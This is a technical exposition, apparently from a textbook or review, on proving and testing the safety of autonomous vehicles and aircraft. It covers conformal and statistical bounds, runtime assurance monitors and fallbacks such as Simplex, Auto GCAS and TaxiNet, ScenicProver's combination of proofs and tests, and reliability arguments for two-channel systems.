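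The overall figure is also an average over conditions. If 5% of driving takes place at dusk, an overall figure of 99% could mean 99.9% by day and only 82% at dusk. Separate limits for different conditions help. Zheng and colleagues mention that engineers can include state-dependent conformal bounds in the interface between perception and the rest of the system.

A limit for one reading also does not cover a whole drive. At ten readings a second, an error rate of 1% means about six violations a minute. Engineers can instead record the largest error on each drive and apply the method to those values. This requires the drives to be exchangeable, but not the readings within a drive.

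Exchangeability can fail because of the braking system itself. If people drove the car while the engineers collected the images, they probably kept larger gaps than the automatic controller will, so close-range images will be more common in operation than in the calibration set.

### When the tests differ from the road

It is easy to overestimate how independent test readings are. Suppose a system takes ten readings a second over a hundred ten-minute drives, and none of the 600,000 readings fails. Treating the readings as independent gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 5 per million readings. But readings from one drive share a street, weather and sunlight. If each drive counts as one test, the upper bound is 3% per drive. Dong and colleagues deal with this dependence by counting only the image in which an object first appears.

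*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests that may be correlated. It finds that, when prior evidence is weak, a long run of successes can eventually lower confidence in a reliability bound. In the worst case, the successes come from a system that falls just short of the bound and whose successes tend to follow one another.

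The operational profile can also be wrong, or it can change after testing (distribution shift). TaxiNet's accuracy is 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones, so it gets the heading wrong for 12.5% of images if a tenth of them are dark, and for 27.4% if half are. Developers often collect equal numbers of examples for each category, so even their original data may not match the profile. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data and updating the profile during operation. A more cautious team can report a bound for each condition and rely only on the worst. This requires no weights, but the list of conditions must still be complete. Any fixed profile is useless if an adversary searches for inputs that make the network fail.

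Simulation can provide millions of tests, but they bound the failure probability only in the simulator. To get a bound for the road, engineers can repeat real approaches in simulation and count the cases in which only the real one fails. The real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability of such a mismatch. After 3,000 matched pairs without a mismatch, the mismatch probability could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence. Even if the network never fails in simulation, the bound for the road is therefore 0.1%, the same as from the 3,000 real tests alone. Simulation still helps engineers find failures, and with separate evidence for the simulator's accuracy it could support a tighter bound.

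Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once computers make long tests easy to run, doubts about the test equipment and the test oracle, which decides whether each result is correct, become more important. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure probability doubles. If it makes the same mistakes as the network, for example because another network labelled the images, no number of tests will reveal those failures.

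### Retraining

All these bounds apply to a network with fixed parameters. Retraining usually changes all the parameters, and the new network may fail where the old one succeeded. Similarly, repairing ordinary software can add a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the possible loss of reliability from a bad repair has no limit, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be a long run without failures.

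As Salako and Muhammad recount, Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that after a repair, assessors should keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. This is more conservative than starting a new count. In the example that took 4,602 demands without failure, one failure raises the total to 9,229. With the conservative priors, the total is 52,320 to 62,567.

Engineers can reuse old test images by running the retrained network on them and comparing its readings with the known gaps. This gives a valid bound for single readings if the images played no part in the retraining. The bound does not cover whole drives, because the retrained network's different readings would make the car brake differently and so lead to different images.

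Each use of a test set to choose between networks weakens the evidence from that test set. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each fail 0.1% of the time, and accepts the first to pass 3,000 tests. The team then claims with 95% confidence that the accepted network fails less than 0.1% of the time. Each network has a 5% chance of passing all the tests, so if their results are independent, the team has a 64% chance of accepting one and making this false claim. To avoid this, the team has to test the chosen network on new data.

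Frequent updates also limit the failure rates that road experience can demonstrate. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulates about 300,000 hours a month. If the manufacturer installs a retrained network every month, the road evidence for any one network cannot support a claim of a failure rate below about 1 in 100,000 hours at 95% confidence, even if no car fails.

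## Verified monitors and fallback controllers

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor overrides an untrusted component before it can cause harm. This avoids part of the problem with frequent retraining, because the safety proof covers the monitor and a fallback controller and stays valid when engineers retrain the untrusted component.

Fighter aircraft already use runtime assurance, with the human pilot as the untrusted component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

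### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the mid-1990s, is a common form of runtime assurance. Zheng and colleagues also recommend it for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models. In a car with a learned planner, it could repeat these steps every 0.1 s:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as accelerating at 3 m/s².
2. The monitor predicts the car's speed and its gap to the obstacle after 0.1 s of that action.
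3. The monitor checks whether full braking from the predicted state would still stop the car in time.
4. If it would, the car carries out the action. If not, a simple fallback controller takes over and brakes fully.

Suppose the brakes achieve 8 m/s² without delay and the measurements are exact. The car then needs *v*²/16 metres to stop from a speed *v*. Two consecutive checks could look like this:

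| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed | 15.0 m/s | 15.3 m/s |
| Current gap | 17.0 m | 15.5 m |
| Predicted speed | 15.3 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| Predicted gap | 15.5 m | 13.9 m |
| Braking distance from predicted speed | 14.6 m | 15.2 m |
| Decision | Accept | Brake fully |

At the second check, the car can still stop with 0.9 m to spare. A monitor that evaluated only the current state would therefore accept the second action too. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s, even if it braked fully from the next check. A real monitor must also allow for brake delay and measurement error, as the 29 m threshold did.

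### What engineers have to prove

A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. This is a stricter condition than not having crashed yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. Engineers have to prove three things:

- The car starts in a recoverable state.
- Whenever the monitor accepts an action, the car is still in a recoverable state at the next check.
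- Whenever the fallback takes over in a recoverable state, it keeps the car in recoverable states.

By induction, the car never crashes, whatever the planner proposes. The second condition also requires the monitor to finish each check before the next one is due, and the planner must not be able to delay the monitor or overwrite its memory. If both run on one processor, a verified kernel such as seL4 can help isolate them from each other.

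The formula *v*²/16 is enough for a car driving straight at an obstacle, but more complicated vehicles may have no known formula. For those, the monitor can instead simulate the fallback manoeuvre from the predicted state. It accepts the action if the simulated manoeuvre avoids every obstacle and ends in a state where the vehicle can safely remain. A car could stand still in a safe place, an aeroplane could fly in a holding circle, and a spacecraft could stay in a safe orbit.

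Simulation handles changing surroundings better than a fixed formula does, but its predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. It also checks only a finite number of moments, so it could miss a collision that happens between checks unless engineers add a margin.

Even the fallback can be a learned component if a program checks its manoeuvres by simulating them. The vehicle stores the last manoeuvre that passed the check and follows it if the fallback fails to find a new one. The proof then depends on the checking program and on the vehicle's ability to follow the manoeuvres.

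### Shields

A shield corrects single actions and leaves the planner in charge, whereas the Simplex architecture hands control to a different controller. In the second check above, a shield would look for an action that keeps the car in a recoverable state and is as close as possible to the planner's proposal. Braking at about 3.5 m/s² for 0.1 s is just enough, but it uses up the whole margin, so the shield has to command full braking from the next step on.

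To make the intervention smoother, engineers can limit how quickly the margin may shrink, so that the shield starts braking earlier and more gently. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. It requires derivatives of the vehicle model and an optimisation at every step, which adds to the trusted base. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applies assurance arguments to a neural network controller with this kind of filter, to help it meet the US military's airworthiness criteria.

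A shield needs a set of recoverable states, because an action that looks harmless now can make a later collision unavoidable. Pasareanu points out that the assumption monitors for TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing network, can prevent errors earlier than a shield can, because they check the network's estimates instead of the controller's actions.

### Shared sensors and missing fallbacks

Runtime assurance removes the need to prove the learned planner safe, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that developers still need some confidence in the planner. A planner that constantly proposes dangerous actions would make the car brake all the time, and any gap in the monitor's proof would matter far more often.

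The proof also assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the car and its surroundings. Suppose the planner and the monitor rely on the same camera network, and it misses a pedestrian. The planner proposes to keep driving, and the monitor accepts because it finds no obstacle in its input. Both programs work as specified, but the car hits the pedestrian. The simplified braking system of Vin and colleagues has a similar weakness, since its throttle controller and brake filter use the same fused distance.

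A monitor with its own radar could catch this error, as long as the radar detects the pedestrian. Separate sensors can still fail together, so the assurance case needs evidence about joint failures.

The network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for a system that estimates an aircraft's position from images of the runway. A monitor can then switch to the fallback when the uncertainty grows too large, but this doesn't help if the network's output is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

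In some situations, no safe fallback exists. If a crate falls off a lorry just ahead, the car is outside the recoverable set before the monitor can act. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. Engineers therefore have to show that such situations are rare enough, or restrict the ODD to exclude them.

Two fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. One design deals with the most critical threat first, so the aircraft avoids the ground but may cross the boundary. An integrated design could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

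### Runtime assurance for TaxiNet

Collins Aerospace built a runtime assurance system for Boeing's experimental taxiing platform. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors. Three of them estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line without using the network:

- The GPS monitor calculates the distance from the aircraft's measured velocity. The system normally prefers this estimate.
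- The computer-vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor calculates the distance from measured accelerations when neither of the other two is available.

The fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. The system uses this check to decide whether the aircraft can resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

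A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then chooses normal speed, slow speed or a halt, based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it stopped. Slowing down first can avoid an unnecessary stop on the runway, because it gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. Halving the speed also cuts the braking distance to a quarter.

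The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to guide the aircraft at 4 p.m. Another was trained only on afternoon images and had to guide it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the system can catch a serious defect, but not how often it would miss one.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs that the code meets them. It also used a verification tool to check the contracts between the system's parts. The assurance case needs other evidence that the GPS signal is accurate and that the vision monitor finds the line, because these proofs do not establish either claim.

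Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for aircraft taxiing, because GPS and a map provide a second way to measure the aircraft's position. This is harder for pedestrian recognition, because no map shows where pedestrians are and a simple distance sensor cannot tell a pedestrian from a harmless object.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

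Some of a proof's assumptions are impossible to observe directly. The braking proof assumes a dry road, for example, but the car can only infer this from other measurements. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate at run time how likely it is that a proof still applies. Their method has three steps:

1. Prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold.
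2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate it on recorded data. If a monitor is calibrated, the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases in which the monitor reports 80%.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs into a single confidence that the proof applies.

If a proof needs two assumptions to hold and a separate monitor estimates the probability of each, the simplest way to combine the estimates is to multiply them. Two estimates of 90% give 81%, which is exact if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. A weighted average would give 90%, which is too high. The average is even more misleading when the estimates are 99% and 20%, because with equal weights it is about 60% even though one assumption probably fails.

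Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for imperfect monitors. If the product of the monitors' outputs is *x* and their calibration errors are at most *e*₁ and *e*₂, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (*x* − *e*₁)(*x* − *e*₂), provided *x* is at least as large as both errors. For a product of 81% and errors of at most 5 percentage points, the guaranteed probability is only 0.76², or about 58%. The bound is low partly because it uses only the product, which could come from many different pairs of outputs.

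The bound treats the two assumptions as independent given the product. Ruchkin and colleagues call this conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but the effect of a shared cause depends on how the assumptions combine. A shared cause makes them fail together more often. If the proof needs both assumptions, the product is then too low, which is safe. If the proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work, the calculated confidence is too high.

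They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. In the first, an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. One monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor noise are within the range the proof covers. The other checks whether the last six observations fit the model, which assumes the gentler of two possible slopes. They recorded 2,002 runs.

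The second system is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay 10 to 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. Its monitors check whether the vehicle's position and heading are in the proved region and whether it moves as the model predicts. The team recorded 194 runs. In a third of the runs, on average, a fin could get stuck, which violates the model.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5. To find the worst overestimate, Ruchkin and colleagues sorted the outputs into ten confidence bands and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of its cases that were safe.

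| Monitor | Ranking score: car | Ranking score: underwater vehicle | Worst overestimate: car | Worst overestimate: underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 | 46 points | 32 points |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 | 44 points | 32 points |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 | 18 points | 18 points |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 | 47 points | 42 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.83 | None | 14 points |
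| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.92 | 57 points | 22 points |

The product ranked cases better than either monitor alone, and its worst overestimate was much smaller. Logistic regression did better than the product in some respects, but it needs data recorded from both monitors at once, whereas the product lets teams develop and calibrate their monitors independently.

An overestimate of 18 points is still large for a safety claim, so Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. For the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overestimated safety in any band, but its average calibration error rose from 11 to 31 points. For the car, the worst overestimate hardly changed. The experiments tested whether the monitors could predict failures, but not whether a fallback could then have prevented them.

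### False alarms and the hazards of switching

A monitor that intervenes too often can make a system less safe, because people turn it off. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In flight tests, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from these tests that an automatic recovery would not disturb pilots if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

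Emergencies are rare, so even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a car's monitor runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10 million checks. In 1,000 hours it makes 36 million checks and raises 3.6 false alarms on average. If one real emergency occurs in that time, most of the car's emergency stops are unnecessary.

Good estimates can be hard to separate from bad ones, as in the case of TaxiNet's runtime guard, which looks for patterns in the network's internal values. The guard accepted 9,125 of 11,108 images and rejected the other 1,983. The accuracy figures imply that the network had the correct position band for about 930 of the rejected images, although it may have had the wrong heading for some of them. The guard also accepted about 3,100 of the roughly 4,200 images for which the network had the wrong position. Pasareanu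 suggests handing control to the pilot only after a set number of violations, which reduces unnecessary handovers but delays necessary ones.

If the fallback returns control to the planner as soon as the car is back inside the boundary, the planner may accelerate again and trigger another intervention. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out the brakes and jolts the passengers. A latched system avoids chatter by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a collision-free course or a human's approval, but this makes the interruption longer.

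The fallback can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if an aircraft's navigation system reported the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it depends on and does not intervene if one has failed. The designers also block the manoeuvre during landing and aerial refuelling. A car's fallback needs similar conditions for not intervening, and the car has no protection when one of them applies.

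### A road car with two driving stacks

According to NVIDIA's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Software Debuts in All-New Mercedes-Benz CLA*, a learned "end-to-end" stack does the core driving in the new CLA, while a classical safety stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and "safety guardrails". NVIDIA validates its models in detailed simulations and markets the system as "Level 2++". At Level 2, a human driver has to supervise the car, so the driver is a further fallback.

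RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two stacks' paths, usually the learned stack's. That would differ from Simplex, in which the learned planner stays in control unless its action would leave the recoverable set. RoboHorizon also reports that both stacks run on a single chip, in which case a fault in that chip could disable both.

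NVIDIA's description documents a design with two stacks but does not prove that the classical stack will catch the learned stack's errors. A proof would require a precise set of recoverable states for each traffic situation, a guarantee that the car switches in time, and a bound on what the sensors can miss. The CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, provides evidence from testing, and NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed to it. However, a good result in fixed test scenarios does not show how often both stacks would overlook the same pedestrian.

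## Combining proofs and test results in one system-level bound

The assurance case for the braking system contains a theorem about the brake filter, a statistical bound for perception and a figure for the brakes. To find out how often the car keeps its distance, engineers need a rule for combining these results that is valid even if nobody knows how the failures are related.

### Adding up the failures

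Suppose that perception meets its contract on at least 99% of drives and the brakes meet theirs on at least 98%. In 1,000 drives, on average, at most 10 have a perception failure and at most 20 have a brake failure. At most 30 drives have a failure of either kind, so both parts work on at least 97%. This is the union bound. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, they hold together with a probability of at least

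*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

A proved part counts as having a probability of 1, so including the brake filter leaves the bound unchanged at 0.99 + 0.98 + 1 − 2 = 0.97. The trusted base behind the proof still needs its own support.

The two test results also have confidence levels. If each is 99.9% and the two sets of tests are independent, both bounds are correct in 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of repetitions. We can then claim with about 99.8% confidence that the car's parts all work on at least 97% of drives. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proves a version that doesn't need independent tests. It adds the 0.1% chance of error in each bound and subtracts the total from 100%, which again gives 99.8%. The results of the two rules differ more at low confidence levels. Two results at 70% confidence combine to 49% if the tests are independent and to only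 40% if they may not be.

The failures don't have to be independent under either rule. If the failure rates are exactly 1% and 2%, independent failures would leave 97.02% of drives without a failure. If every perception failure happened on a drive with a brake failure, the figure would be 98%. The worst-case figure of 97% is therefore at most one percentage point too low. At the same failure rates, a common cause, such as heavy rain that blinds the camera and lengthens the braking distance, increases the share of drives without a failure because both failures then occur on one drive instead of two.

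The bound gets weaker as the number of tested parts grows. In this table, each part works on at least 99% of drives, at 99.9% confidence:

| Tested parts | Union bound | If failures were independent | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 36.6% | 90.5% |

To get a bound of 99% for a system with 20 tested parts, engineers would need a bound of about 99.95% for each part. At an overall confidence of 95%, that takes about 11,900 tests per part without a failure, or about 239,000 in total if they test each part separately. Testing the whole system would take only 299 tests without a failure. Dividing a system saves tests if proofs cover some of the parts, or if engineers often change one part and can keep the evidence for the others.

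*Reasoning with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) presents a more detailed alternative that connects contracts in a network and uses a Bayesian network to calculate confidence in an assurance case. A Bayesian network can represent rain as a common cause of camera and brake failures, so it can give a more precise figure than the union bound. But engineers must estimate how likely each failure is in rain and in dry weather, and a wrong estimate can make the result too optimistic.

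All the probabilities in a union bound must use the same unit, such as a single command or a whole drive. If the brakes work for 99% of braking commands and a drive contains ten commands, the brakes may fail on up to 10% of drives. Adding the brakes' 1% failure rate per command to another component's failure rate per drive could therefore understate the brakes' share of the risk by up to a factor of ten.

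### How ScenicProver combines evidence

ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues first posted in November 2025, automates these calculations. Its users describe the environment in Scenic, a programming language for random scenarios, and write a contract for each component. The tool then obtains a lower bound on the probability of each contract in one of three ways:

- **Tests:** It simulates randomly drawn scenarios, counts the runs that satisfy the contract and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound.
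- **Proofs:** It assigns a probability of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if Lean rejects it.
- **Assumptions:** It uses a probability and a confidence level that the user enters, for example from separate brake tests.

Different operations on contracts have different rules for the resulting probability:

| Operation | Purpose | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Replace a contract with a weaker one | Unchanged |
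| Composition | Combine the contracts of connected parts | *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 |
| Conjunction and strong merge | Combine two contracts for the same part and require both | *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 |
| Weak merge | Combine contracts that cover different conditions | Weighted average |

Vin and colleagues introduced weak merge to avoid testing where a proof already applies. Suppose good conditions make up 35% of runs, and a proof shows the measured distance is always accurate in them. In the other 65% of runs, tests show it is accurate at least 93% of the time. The lower bound on accuracy across all runs is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.93, or about 95.5%.

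The tool doesn't need the 35% figure in advance. It draws random scenarios and checks whether each one meets the proof's assumptions. If one does, the tool counts it as a success without simulating it, which leaves all the simulation time for the other scenarios. This works if the starting state determines whether the assumptions hold for the whole run, as it does when the weather and the width of the car ahead stay fixed. If rain could begin halfway through a run, the tool would have to simulate the run to check the assumptions.

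The merged contract ensures only that one of the two original guarantees holds. If perception were accurate to 0.1 m in good conditions and to 2 m in others, the merged contract would guarantee only 2 m. In the braking study, both contracts require the same accuracy, so merging them does not weaken the guarantee.

ScenicProver prints the result as a text assurance case. A reviewer can trace the top-level figure to the individual proofs, test counts and assumptions.

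### The braking study

The top claim in the braking study is that the car always stays more than 5 m from the car ahead. Perception meets its contract in a run if the measured distance is always within 0.1 m of the true distance. The proof about the median filter covers runs without rain or snow in which the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide, about 35% of all runs. The proof relies on the radar and laser makers' guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed to hold.

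They compared this analysis with one that tests perception in all conditions and doesn't use the guarantees. Each analysis had eight hours of simulation. The counts below exclude runs that the tool rejected.

| | Without the guarantees | With the guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
| Runs counted as successes because of the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Runs with a perception failure | 220 | 197 |
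| Share of runs without a failure | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Bound for perception, at 99.9% confidence | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Assumed bound for the brakes, at 99.9% confidence | 99% | 99% |
| Bound for the whole system, at 99.8% confidence | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The last row follows from the union bound, since 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59. With the guarantees, the tool reached a better bound in 15 minutes than it did in eight hours without them.

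Vin and colleagues' printed assurance case shows that the tests behind the weaker result checked the perception contract, and that the tool then added the same proofs and brake assumption. They describe this result as what testing the whole system would give, but a test of the whole car would count as failures only the runs in which it came within 5 m of the car ahead. Many readings off by more than 0.1 m are harmless, so such a test might well have given a figure higher than 91.55%, and perhaps higher than 94.59%.

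The failure counts are also hard to reconcile. Perception failed in 6.1% of runs in the first analysis and 3.6% in the second, a larger difference than chance would explain. The two rates should have been about the same if the simulated radar and laser always met their guarantees, because perception could not then have failed in good conditions. The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken their guarantees in good conditions, in which case the proof's assumption is false even in the simulator. The two sets of runs may also have differed in some other way, although both used the same scenario file. The lower failure rate accounts for 2.55 of the 3.04 percentage points gained, and the larger number of runs accounts for the other 0.49.

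The result depends heavily on the guarantees. If each sensor met its guarantee in only 99% of runs in good conditions, both would do so in at least 98%, and the system's bound would fall by up to 0.35 × 2 = 0.7 percentage points.

The top-level theorem assumes that the car starts from a standstill at a sufficient distance and that the car ahead never slows down faster than this car can under full braking, so it does not cover a car ahead that hits a wall. Even then, a bound of 94.59% allows the car to come too close in up to about one run in 18. These results apply only to the simulator, where random noise stands in for the camera network's errors.

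### The drone study

In the second study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind. It has to stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer whenever it is far enough away. It gets one position reading from satellite navigation and another from camera images combined with motion sensor data. A median filter combines the two readings with the previous estimate.

Vin and colleagues assumed that both sensors are accurate to within 0.3 m when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 m/s. They also assumed a limit on how far the drone's movements differ from its commands in moderate wind. They proved contracts for the median filter and the controllers in Lean, so the claim follows without simulation for the 53% of runs that meet all these conditions. The tool used its simulation time for the other 47%.

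| After eight hours | Whole-drone testing | Proofs and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Runs counted as successes because of the proofs | 0 | 1,980 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Bound, at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

This comparison is fairer because the baseline tests the top-level claim itself. The bound on the failure probability falls by roughly half, from 0.39% to 0.19%, because the proofs cover about half of the runs. If they covered 90%, the same number of simulations would give a bound about ten times lower than whole-drone testing gives, provided there were still no failures.

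The proofs now take little work to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, so the AI tool cannot make its task easier by weakening them. The drone proofs' assumptions about sensors and wind would still need evidence from measurements, such as wind-tunnel tests.

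### When one channel may be perfect

The union bound applies when every part has to work. If a car has two separate channels that can each trigger the brakes, only one of them has to work. Two channels that each miss one emergency in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if they failed independently, but some emergencies are hard for both. Suppose that 1% of emergencies are hard, and that each channel misses 10% of these and none of the others, so each still misses one emergency in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the hard cases, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all emergencies, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate under full independence.

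According to *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012), experiments have repeatedly confirmed that separately developed programs don't fail independently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) tests for independence between two channels that detect obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. The method records which pixels are essential to each channel's classifications, applies a chi-squared test to these pixel patterns, and then multiplies the channels' rates of missed obstacles. This evidence of independence is indirect, and the test may miss a dependence that matters for very rare joint failures.

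Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by making one channel so simple that it may have no faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

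Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability *p*_A. Channel B is "imperfect" with probability *p*_B, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. This leaves four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | System works | System works |
| A fails | System works | System may fail |

The system can fail only in the last case, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*_A × *p*_B.

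If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails with a probability of at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

The equality holds only if A's failure is independent of B's imperfection. This is much easier to justify than assuming that A and B fail independently. B either has a fault or doesn't, however difficult the next demand is, so once *p*_A is known, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the chance that A will fail on that demand. The inequality holds even under the worst dependence between their failures, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

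B is perfect if it never fails in a way that matters for safety. A correct proof is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*_B between 0.01% and 1% credible for a simple channel with thorough verification. If B fails a single test, *p*_B becomes 1 and the bound rises to *p*_A. A camera network cannot serve as B, but it could be part of A, with a verified braking rule as B.

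### Shared doubts and shared sensors

The theorem treats *p*_A and *p*_B as known numbers, but assessors have to estimate them, and their uncertainty about the two may be correlated. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, for example, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make a fault in B more likely.

Suppose that assessors think there is a 90% chance that the developers understood the requirements well:

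| Requirements | Chance | *p*_A | *p*_B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0000025 |
| Badly understood | 10% | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 0.0003025 |
| Average | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0000325 |

The averages are the same as in the first example, but the average product is more than three times the product of the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) confirm that the theorem does not require failures to be independent, but that it leaves this problem unsolved.

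Littlewood and Rushby suggest collecting all the shared doubts in one term, *C*, and assuming that the system always fails if one of them turns out to be justified. The bound then becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B,

where *p*_A and *p*_B are now the assessors' average estimates, leaving out the shared doubts. With *C* at one in 100,000, the example gives about two in 100,000. Improving the channels helps only up to a point. Even if *p*_A and *p*_B were both 0.0001, with a product of one in 100 million, the system's bound would still be slightly above one in 100,000. Britain's nuclear regulation recommends a similar limit on claims about common-cause faults.

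They also describe a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't need *C*. Assessors can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that *p*_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that *p*_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. The result gives no limit for the other 15%, so it doesn't establish a low average failure probability.

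A shared sensor undermines the theorem more directly. If both braking channels use the same camera network, and it misses the obstacle in one emergency out of 2,000, then even with perfect software in B the system fails at least that often, which is 50 times the calculated bound.

Giving B its own radar helps, but the radar will eventually miss something too, so B as a whole is no longer possibly perfect. The theorem still applies to B's software. The system can fail if A fails and either the radar misleads B or B's software is imperfect. The union bound lets engineers add the probabilities of these two cases. If A and the radar fail together in at most one emergency out of 10,000, the total is at most 0.0001 + 0.00001, almost all of it from the sensors. To support the one-in-10,000 figure with tests at 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 random emergencies without a joint failure.

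A second channel can also brake when it shouldn't, and the other channel cannot prevent this. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 example, American Airlines Flight 903. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked exactly as specified, but its rule did not match the real danger. How often such a rule matches the danger varies between situations, so engineers have to measure it.

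### Two arguments for the same claim

Engineers can also support a single claim with two separate arguments, or "legs". For the brake filter, one leg could be a proof and the other a long series of tests. Engineers hope that such a multi-legged argument will still support the claim if one leg fails.

Suppose the proof leaves a 5% doubt about the claim and the tests leave a 10% doubt. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both the proof and the tests are wrong is 0.5%. But if engineers wrote the test oracle from the same specification used in the proof, an error in that specification would undermine both. If the specification accounts for three percentage points of each doubt and the rest is independent, the combined doubt is about 3.1%. If we don't know how the doubts are related, the only safe figure is the smaller of the two, 5%. The tests then add nothing to the guaranteed confidence,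 although they may still find faults.

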